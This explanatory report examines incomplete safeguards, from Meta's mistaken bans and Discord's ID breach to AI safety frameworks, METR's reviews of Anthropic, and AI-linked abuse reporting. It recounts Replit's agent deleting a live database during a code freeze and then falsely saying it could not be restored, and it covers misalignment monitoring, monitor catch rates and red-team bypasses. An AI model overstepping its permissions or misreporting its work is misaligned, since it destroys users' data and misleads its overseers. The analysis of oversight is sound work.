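Wrongly accusing someone of child abuse is much more serious than wrongly removing a video. In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta, which owns both platforms, had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans, according to CTV News. A petition had over 36,000 signatures, according to *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, the Annapurna Express' summary of the BBC's reporting.

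In a BBC story republished by RTC 89FM, a man from Aberdeen whom the BBC called David said Instagram suspended him on June 4. He appealed the same day. Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts, and he lost years of photos and messages. Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old in the Netherlands, lost an account with more than 5,000 followers that she used to promote her dress shop.

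A California user named Urbina also appealed. "Not even a minute later it said I got denied," she told the local television station ABC7 News in *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*. Meta restored accounts after the station asked about them. Its spokesperson said the company acts against accounts that break its rules and that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

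BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that when a suspended user appeals, Meta promises to look at the account and then either reinstates the user or makes the ban permanent. A reviewer would struggle to look properly at an account in under a minute, so software may have decided Urbina's appeal, though Meta has not confirmed this. If the same software decided both the suspension and the appeal, or if both decisions relied on the same signals, the appeal would tend to repeat the original mistake.

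The rules are also strictest for offences where a mistaken accusation does the most harm. According to AARP, Meta usually gives several warnings before it closes an account, but it disables an account after a single offence involving child sexual exploitation. This is reasonable because a warning would leave a real abuser free to contact more children. But disabling the account immediately leaves an innocent user with only an appeal, and limited time to make it.

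Mistakes can also spread from one account to others. In a letter to the Senate, Meta (2026) explained that when it disables an account for a severe violation of this kind, it also tries to disable other accounts it believes belong to the same person, and restricts the person's devices from opening new ones. In early 2025 it removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts over sexualised comments or requests for sexual images, and another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to them, or nearly four extra accounts for each one it detected directly. The policy makes it harder for abusers to come back, but when the first decision is wrong, the person can lose their other accounts too.

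Meta acknowledged a fault that affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It said it uses both people and AI to enforce its rules. Meta took action on Boussihmed's account and two others after the BBC raised them, but did not comment to the BBC on the three cases. The BBC noted that Meta had changed its policy on child sexual exploitation three times since July 17 and had not said whether the changes affected these users.

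These complaints do not show how often Meta bans accounts by mistake. People contact journalists when they feel wronged, some of them may have broken the rules, and anyone can sign a petition. The restored accounts are better evidence of mistakes, because Meta reversed those decisions. But even a low error rate could explain them all. If 99% of its 635,000 removals were correct, Meta would still have banned 6,350 accounts by mistake.

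In the European Union, users whose appeals to Meta fail can complain to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes with platforms. It looked at 4,600 cases of people who said Meta had wrongly banned them, and Meta provided evidence in fewer than 100, according to Feedbagel's *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals*, which summarises a BBC story. The Centre usually couldn't tell whether a ban was wrong, because only Meta could show what the user had posted. The appeal route was a partly built safeguard, because it had staff but lacked the records it needed.

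WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported that the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation, had urged the company to make account bans more transparent and appeals fairer. The station had spoken to a private tutor and to a student who sometimes worked at a preschool, both banned over alleged child exploitation. The accusation itself could harm them, whether or not they got their accounts back.

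The Annapurna Express reported that reaching a person at Meta often required Meta Verified, a paid subscription. If that is how people get mistakes corrected, the fallback works best for those who can pay or interest a journalist.

### Age checks and the Discord breach

Appeals require evidence, and storing that evidence can be risky. In September 2025, for example, hackers broke into the systems of a company that helped Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, with customer support.

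Discord users who disagreed with the result of an age check could appeal by sending a photo of a government ID, which the support company reviewed. This fallback was similar to ID.me's video calls. Discord told The Record that about 70,000 users may have had their ID photos exposed. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers also got names, email addresses, billing information, IP addresses and messages to the support teams.

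Discord stressed that the attack was "not a breach of Discord" but of an outside company, 5CA, according to Fortune (2026). That fairly describes where the hackers got in, but it makes little difference to users, who had sent their documents because Discord required them to prove their age. Discord said the hackers' figures for how much they had taken were incorrect and part of an attempt to extort money. It refused to pay, secured the affected systems, contacted the people affected and stopped working with 5CA.

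This could happen without the main age check collecting identity documents from everyone, because the fallback collected them from people who were not satisfied with the main check and stored them with support messages. A designer who reviewed only the main check for privacy would have missed the most sensitive data in the system.

The number of images a breach could expose depends as much on how long a company keeps them as on how many it receives. Suppose a fallback handles 1,000 documents a month. If the company keeps each image for two years, it will eventually hold 24,000. If it deletes each image after a week, it will hold about 230, so a breach would expose about a hundredth as many even though the company checks the same number of people.

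Deleting evidence too early can hurt a user who wants to challenge the second decision too. The company could record the kind of document in its audit log and delete the image once the time for appeals has passed. An auditor could still count how many appeals succeeded and find reviewers who refused unusually many people. A user with an individual complaint could send the document again.

Breaches like this are a reason to improve the fallbacks, but they don't prove that platforms should stop checking ages. Some children are safer when adults can't easily pose as teenagers. And if platforms removed the fallback, adults whom the software mistook for children would have no way to correct the error.

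Pressure for stricter age checks is growing. New Mexico sued Meta for exposing children to sexual exploitation and other harms, and won penalties and payments of $942 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists "rigorous age verification" among five years of supervised reforms, but notes that the court did not require what the state calls hard age verification and left that choice to the legislature. The state wants a law requiring it. Such a law would send many more people to whatever fallback each platform has, so legislators would do well to decide, before the checks begin, how long companies may keep the documents.

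In February 2026, Fortune reported that another Discord vendor was under scrutiny for how it handled sensitive user information. A company can replace a weak vendor, but the new vendor needs much the same documents to do the job.

### Why police may need a warrant

US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they know about it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit whose CyberTipline passes them to police. The law does not require platforms to look for the material. It also does not require them to send timely or substantive information, as NCMEC vice president Shehan (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, so a platform can comply with the law and still send a report that nobody can use.

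Police may need a warrant to open a file that a platform has reported if no one at the platform has looked at it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, police can usually view the same file without a warrant, because they learn nothing the company had not already discovered. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this reasoning, known as the private-search doctrine, to a package that FedEx employees had opened before federal agents examined it.

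Hash matching complicates this because someone at the company once viewed a file with the same hash, but nobody there has viewed the one in the suspect's account. In a 2021 case before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Google had reported four email attachments that no one at Google had opened. NCMEC forwarded them without opening them, and a police officer then viewed them without a warrant.

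Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to view a file reported by a platform if it exactly matches one that the company has viewed. Pan (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit in its July 2026 judgment in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, explained that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits do not require a warrant in these cases, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits do. Whether police need a warrant to follow up on the same report can therefore depend on which state they work in.

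On the first view, police know from an exact match what the file contains before they open it, so opening it invades no privacy that the user still had. On the second, nobody has searched this user's file until a person has looked at it. Pan also pointed out that Google's video-matching tool can flag a video if any part of it matches, or if somebody has slightly modified it, so police who open the video might see scenes that nobody at Google has ever seen. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a reason to skip the warrant, and did not decide the question.

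The Johnson case shows how much work can follow when files are reported without anyone viewing them. In October 2020, Google's software sent 19 reports about Johnson's files to NCMEC, whose computers forwarded them without anyone looking. Two months later they reached a detective in Washington, D.C., who opened three or four videos and drafted an application to search Johnson's whole account. A prosecutor pointed out that the detective might have needed a warrant to open those videos. The detective set the application aside and wrote a new one, asking only to watch the videos Google had sent. A magistrate judge refused to sign it because he thought no warrant was necessary. The detective then watched the rest and got the warrant he had originally wanted. Police arrested Johnson in October 2021, a year after Google's reports, although other parts of the investigation also took time.

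Google had at least recorded in its reports that no employee had viewed the files, which let the prosecutor spot the legal problem before the investigation went further. Without that record, police would have had to ask Google or guess whether an employee had viewed them.

Despite the legal doubt, Johnson did not go free. Pan assumed that the detective had broken the rules but let the evidence stand because he had later acted in good faith on the magistrate's advice. In *United States v. Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit found that officers had searched unlawfully but upheld the conviction, according to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026). In these two cases, skipping human review created extra work and legal risk for investigators.

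The more serious harm is delay when a child is in danger. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, citing an earlier Guardian story, reported that getting a warrant can take days or weeks. In February 2026, by contrast, NCMEC staff were able to examine images of an infant's abuse immediately and used data in the files to find a likely address in Louisiana. Police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of NCMEC's referral.

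A platform can avoid the problem by having an employee look at an image before reporting it. At Amazon Photos, human reviewers verify the hash matches that software finds, according to Amazon. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Larger platforms would need many more reviewers, and the work is distressing. Software can spare people some of it. NCMEC, for example, uses hash matching so that its staff don't have to keep viewing the same images.

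### A million reports that nobody could use

Amazon AI Services, by contrast, scanned billions of publicly available items before using them to train AI models, and removed anything that might be child abuse material. In 2025 it sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports about what it had found. Amazon staff later reviewed the reports and concluded that all but 4,376 of them (99.60%) were false positives.

Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag too much. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because losing an innocent picture out of billions does almost no harm, but it is a poor choice for reports to the authorities. Only about one in 250 of Amazon's reports was a real case.

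According to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports did not include the file or its hash, and none gave the location or suspect information that police need. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Amazon's software had detected something, but nobody could use the reports to trace it to its source. Amazon later gave NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed items, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable.

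The reports also misled the public about AI. The CyberTipline's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used for real images in training data, new AI-made images and users' requests to a chatbot. By July 2025, NCMEC had counted 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and The New York Times treated the number as a flood of AI-made abuse images. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that about 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had ticked the box even though, by the company's account, none of its reports concerned AI-made material.

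Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations, Amazon for sending useless reports and NCMEC for a form that did not distinguish between these things. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its systems over several years, but that a better form would not help if companies chose to leave out details. Both points are right, because a form with more boxes would have made it easy for Amazon to explain itself, but Amazon could have done so in one sentence without it.

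Removing Amazon's reports leaves a smaller but still serious problem. For the whole of 2025, NCMEC received about 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a breakdown of the ones that did not come from Amazon:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to alter abuse files without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | over 133,000 |
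| Trying to make abuse material by uploading an image and typing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | about 3,000 |

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gave a lower 2025 total of more than 400,000, up from 4,700 in 2023. This is roughly the 1.5 million minus the false positives that Amazon retracted. The total counts reports, not victims, and AI's role in many of them is still unclear.

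AI-made material was also a small part of the total workload. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of all kinds, containing 61.8 million files. More than a tenth of the reports from companies had too little information to show where the offence happened, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular police force. Reports of adults trying to lure children online more than doubled, to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law required platforms to report them.

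Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that state officials at the trial described many of Meta's tips about child sexual abuse material as "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law. The law pushes companies to report too much, because it requires them to report anything that appears to be abuse and protects them from most lawsuits if they are mistaken. Failing to report a real case is therefore much riskier for a company than sending police a doubtful tip.

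The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation. It is unclear which reports those percentages cover. Meta acknowledged in a letter that some of its reports had not explained why its software had classified a user as a child, so police could not persuade a judge to let them request more records. Meta has since added longer conversation extracts and a better explanation to its reports.

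NCMEC was also partly at fault. It had agreed with Meta that certain lower-priority reports would go to police only for information. In January 2026, Meta found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them to investigators anyway. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images reaching investigators by about 45%. The company has an interest in spreading the blame, but if the figure is even roughly right, this one error accounted for almost half of those reports.

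Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check what its software finds on the public web before it sends a report, and it includes web addresses and the files in its reports. Grindr, a dating app that had included a location in only 4% of its 2025 reports, resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better information and promised to do the same for 54,000 more. Elon Musk's AI company xAI resubmitted all its past reports.

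NCMEC's praise carries some weight because it had been the companies' main critic, though Grassley had reason to present his inquiry as a success. The speed of the repairs suggests that the missing information was seldom hard to provide. NCMEC had raised the problem with TikTok before the inquiry, and TikTok had replied that it had other priorities and could not commit to a date.

### Labels for AI-made media

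Investigators who receive an image of child abuse need to know whether there is a real child to rescue. A reliable label on AI-made images would help them, as well as viewers who want to know whether a news photo is real.

By default, Amazon's image models attach content credentials to their output. These credentials record where a file came from and follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The models also add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image itself.

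A content credential works in four steps:

1. The image generator writes a short record of how it made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and puts that in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key, so that others can check who issued it.
4. It stores the signed record inside the image file, next to the picture.

Software that supports the standard can read the record, check the signature and compare the recorded hash with the picture's current hash. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match.

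The signature makes a record hard to forge but doesn't prevent its removal, which often happens by accident. When a person uploads a photo, the platform usually makes smaller copies that load faster. If its software copies the picture without the record stored beside it, the record is lost, and people who see the post can't tell that there ever was one. A screenshot has the same effect. A watermark can survive ordinary copying because it is part of the picture, but a viewer needs the right detector to find it. Amazon offers a detector for its own watermark, but it doesn't help with images from other companies' models.

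Partial gaps at several steps can combine to leave little coverage. Suppose 60% of AI-made images carry a record when created, half of those records survive the upload, and the platform shows a label for 40% of the surviving records. Viewers would see a label on only 12% of AI-made images (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), even though every company involved could truthfully say that it supports the standard.

The other 88% might be more convincing than before if people have learned to look for a label and take its absence as a sign that a picture is real. That would be false assurance, since an absent label could mean that a camera took the picture, that the AI tool adds no labels, or that the record was lost on the way. These figures are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people think this way.

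Outsiders can test a platform with little effort by uploading an image with a valid record, checking from another account whether the post has a label, and then downloading the image to see whether the record is still in the file. A platform might keep the record but show no label, or show a label but strip the record from the downloadable copy. Testers need both checks to tell whether the platform needs to change what it displays or how it processes files.

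Even if an AI label survives, investigators could not rely on it to rule out a real child victim. The largest group of AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon concerned people using AI to alter existing abuse files. A picture altered this way could carry an accurate record of the AI editing and still show a real child.

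## AI companies' disclosures and outside reviews

Outsiders cannot easily test how an AI company supervises a model it has not released, whereas anyone can test a platform's labels by uploading an image. The public learns about those safeguards mainly from the companies, and occasionally from reviewers given access by the companies. Since January 2026, California has required major AI developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, so a company can now break the law if its plan includes a safeguard it has not put in place.

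### How safety frameworks work

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches them. This should ensure that strong models have expensive safeguards without requiring them for weak ones.

OpenAI and its critics have disagreed about the exact wording of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. At the High threshold, a model could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical threshold, a model could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands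 of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The rules for cybersecurity are roughly these:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | A High standard of security, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
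| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging their research.

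OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2025), an academic study comparing what OpenAI's framework permits with what it claims, concluded that reducing AI's risks requires stronger governance than industry self-regulation.

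### When the capability arrives first

A developer can plan when to build a safeguard, but it can't know exactly what a new model will be able to do. Suppose a company's tests in April show that a newly trained model has crossed a threshold, and the monitoring that its framework requires won't be ready until August. The company could wait and perhaps lose customers to a rival. It could release the model with the monitoring half finished. Or it could look at the test results again and decide that the model has not quite crossed the threshold, much as a US agency can improve its compliance rate by reclassifying a tool.

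Delaying the release does not fully close the gap, because employees may already be using the model. In this example, they could have had it since March, a month before anyone knew it had crossed the threshold and five months before the monitoring was ready.

Companies can shorten the gap by applying stricter safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI uses warning tests for this purpose and may apply the safeguards if a model passes all of them. In early 2026 it did this for one part of its cybersecurity rules but not for another.

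### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, and has since developed much stronger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, reports that this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed all three warning tests. In one of them, it completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, compared with about 53% for its predecessor.

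Within days, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explained that such a release could have violated California's SB 53, which requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bans misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run to millions of dollars.

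OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

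The wording gives both sides some support. OpenAI's framework has a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column, as part of an explanation of how a model might escape OpenAI's control, but not in the safeguards column, which requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had already limited that requirement by the scale of internal use and could have added a condition about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's post from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only area where a High rating triggered misalignment safeguards.

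A defender of OpenAI could answer that safeguards should match risks. If this risk arises only when a model has long-range autonomy, a model without it has little need for the safeguard. Another table in the framework supports this reading. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has both long-range autonomy and High capability in a tracked area. That rule would add little in cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough to trigger the requirement.

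Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for this was thin. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the system card, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular, and its autonomy may have improved without reaching a dangerous level.

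OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, which it was less able to measure. A consistent rule would have required the misalignment safeguards until a good test showed that the model did not need them.

Those safeguards were unfinished. OpenAI had begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, but not in real time. It said this did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal report on safeguards for internal use. On The Midas Project's reading, the safeguard was only partly built, while on OpenAI's, the company had started early on something its rules did not yet require.

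There appears to have been no official ruling on which reading is correct. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the California law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach, including some practices that go beyond the law. A separate legal document may clarify which promises a regulator can enforce, but it could also leave some of the older promises without legal force.

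Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. These rules also give companies a reason to write vague plans, which are harder to break. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring a test for each threshold and a rule for what happens when the test is inconclusive.

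### What OpenAI's figures reveal

OpenAI published much more about its safeguards against outsiders who might use GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it could restrict or ban accounts that kept making them. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. A fast classifier also picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checked whether they were dangerous.

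OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses. If these figures applied to the same traffic and the two stages' errors were independent, the monitor would catch about 70% of dangerous prompts (0.9 × 0.778) and 80% of dangerous responses. Each of these products is c × d for one layer in the earlier harm model. The actual shares are probably higher, because ordinary cases are easier and the monitor checks both the prompt and the response.

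The monitor also raised many false alarms. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged in the difficult test were dangerous. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms to miss fewer real attacks, but it warned that the extra work for human reviewers could delay the discovery of real attackers.

Outside testers found further gaps. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that defeated part of the system on every test prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute found such a method in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the remaining safeguards were strong enough to go ahead and promised to fix the weaknesses. Some experts might disagree with that decision, but they have figures they can use to assess it. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security gave no figures when it called the monitoring of its face-recognition app sufficient.

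### At the next threshold

By the summer of 2026, the debate had shifted to OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical. An unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that, by their reading of the framework, OpenAI already appeared to have a model at that level.

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in another model, Astra. OpenAI maintained that earlier models had reached only High. It introduced stricter security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

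The 2025 framework describes a broader response to a Critical model, halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have considered the new controls adequate, or it may have believed that the rule applied only once it was sure the model was Critical. The announcement did not explain which. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was soon preparing another version of the framework.

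In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. Internal use therefore served partly as a test, so its safeguards needed to be ready before the company knew exactly what they would have to catch. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the check to a point before release.

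OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents was incomplete in mid-2026. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that this monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A model may be safe because its safeguards work or because it is not yet capable of serious harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew this distinction in its review of a risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

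Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on July 15. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the change came after recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

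Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if it occurred. Anthropic was less confident in the safeguards if a model was misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing, and considered them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

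*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

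An invented calculation shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is capable of covert catastrophic harm, a 2% chance that it is misaligned enough to attempt it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall chance is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If the next model is very likely to be capable of such harm, say 80%, and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 0.008, or one in 125. That is 16 times as high, although the safeguards are exactly as good as before. To return to the original risk, the company would have to cut the chance that they fail from 50% to about 3%. It might need to do even better, because a more capable model may also be harder for the same safeguards to stop.

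A company that relies on its model's limited capabilities for safety needs to finish its safeguards before the model's next big improvement. It also needs to measure capabilities well enough to know when the safeguards have become necessary. OpenAI had trouble measuring long-range autonomy this well.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on Anthropic's internal report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions. Anthropic had also announced deeper access for independent evaluators, but too late for this review. None of this answered METR's criticism of the monitoring, but Anthropic's other disclosures are somewhat easier to trust because it let a critic publish.

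METR got much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review concerned the danger that AI could speed up research faster than people can manage the risks. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February edition, had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

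Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research between the two editions. A company may have good reason to do this as it learns more about its models, but anyone comparing the reports then has to work out whether the models, the threshold, or both have changed.

The extra access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate concern because the evidence was about how to do AI research faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot judge the redacted parts themselves, but they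 know that the evidence exists and that somebody outside the company has examined it.

### Replit's code freeze

Frameworks and risk reports mostly cover catastrophes that have not happened, but ordinary products have had smaller failures that users could see. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from Replit that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

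The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Many software teams also enforce a freeze with a setting that rejects changes, so a programmer who forgets about it cannot do much damage. Replit's agent still had permission to alter the database, and no other safeguard was in place to block a harmful change.

Even a very obedient agent may not be safe under this arrangement. If an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent chances to break it, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that works for hours can quickly reach 1,000 steps. A better model would break the freeze less often, but removing its permission to delete data would prevent deletions whatever the model did.

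The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode where users could plan with the agent without it changing anything. These were sensible fixes because they did not depend on the agent following instructions.

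OpenAI used both training and a sandbox to limit the damage GPT-5.3-Codex could cause. Training rewarded the model for leaving a user's conflicting edits alone. By default, the agent also ran in a sandbox that restricted which files it could edit and blocked internet access. Users could loosen these limits, sometimes with good reason, since an agent may need to download a software update. Each exception can make the agent more useful but also gives it more ways to cause damage, so a user who grants one needs to know what protection remains.

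### The missing entries in Copilot's audit log

A gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot was much harder to notice than the Replit failure, which was obvious as soon as Lemkin looked for his data. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's documents, and Microsoft's audit log should record which files it has used. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot could sometimes use a file without leaving the usual entry in the log.

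Microsoft fixed the fault in August and rated it "important". According to Korman, the company did not plan to tell customers about it. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem publicly a year earlier.

Organisations use these logs to find out who has seen confidential material. If an employee leaves for a competitor, an investigator may check which files they opened in their last week. Before the fix, the log could have omitted some of those files, and the investigator would have had no reason to doubt it. An organisation that knew its log was incomplete might have restricted what Copilot could read or kept a second record. The VA, whose clinicians use the related Copilot Chat, is one of many organisations that need to trace what happens to sensitive records.

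Microsoft issued no notice on the grounds that it could install the fix itself, so customers had nothing to do. That makes sense for preventing future gaps, but it does not help a customer who closed an investigation in June after finding nothing in the log and would now want to look again. The fix could not restore entries the system never made. There is no public evidence that anyone used the fault to steal information, but a customer would need the missing entries to find out.

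### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

A safeguard can also work in one version of a product but be missing from another. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

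Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, through which other companies build products on Claude. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the public web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic and the testers described different problems. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards did not cover the developer interface, and people who used its own website were better protected than the test suggested. If the testers are right, the safeguards reached those people but corrected too few mistakes. Anthropic could extend the safeguards to the developer interface, but that would do little to make them correct more mistakes. Testers could check which explanation is right by putting the same questions to the website and the developer interface on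 the same day and publishing separate error rates.

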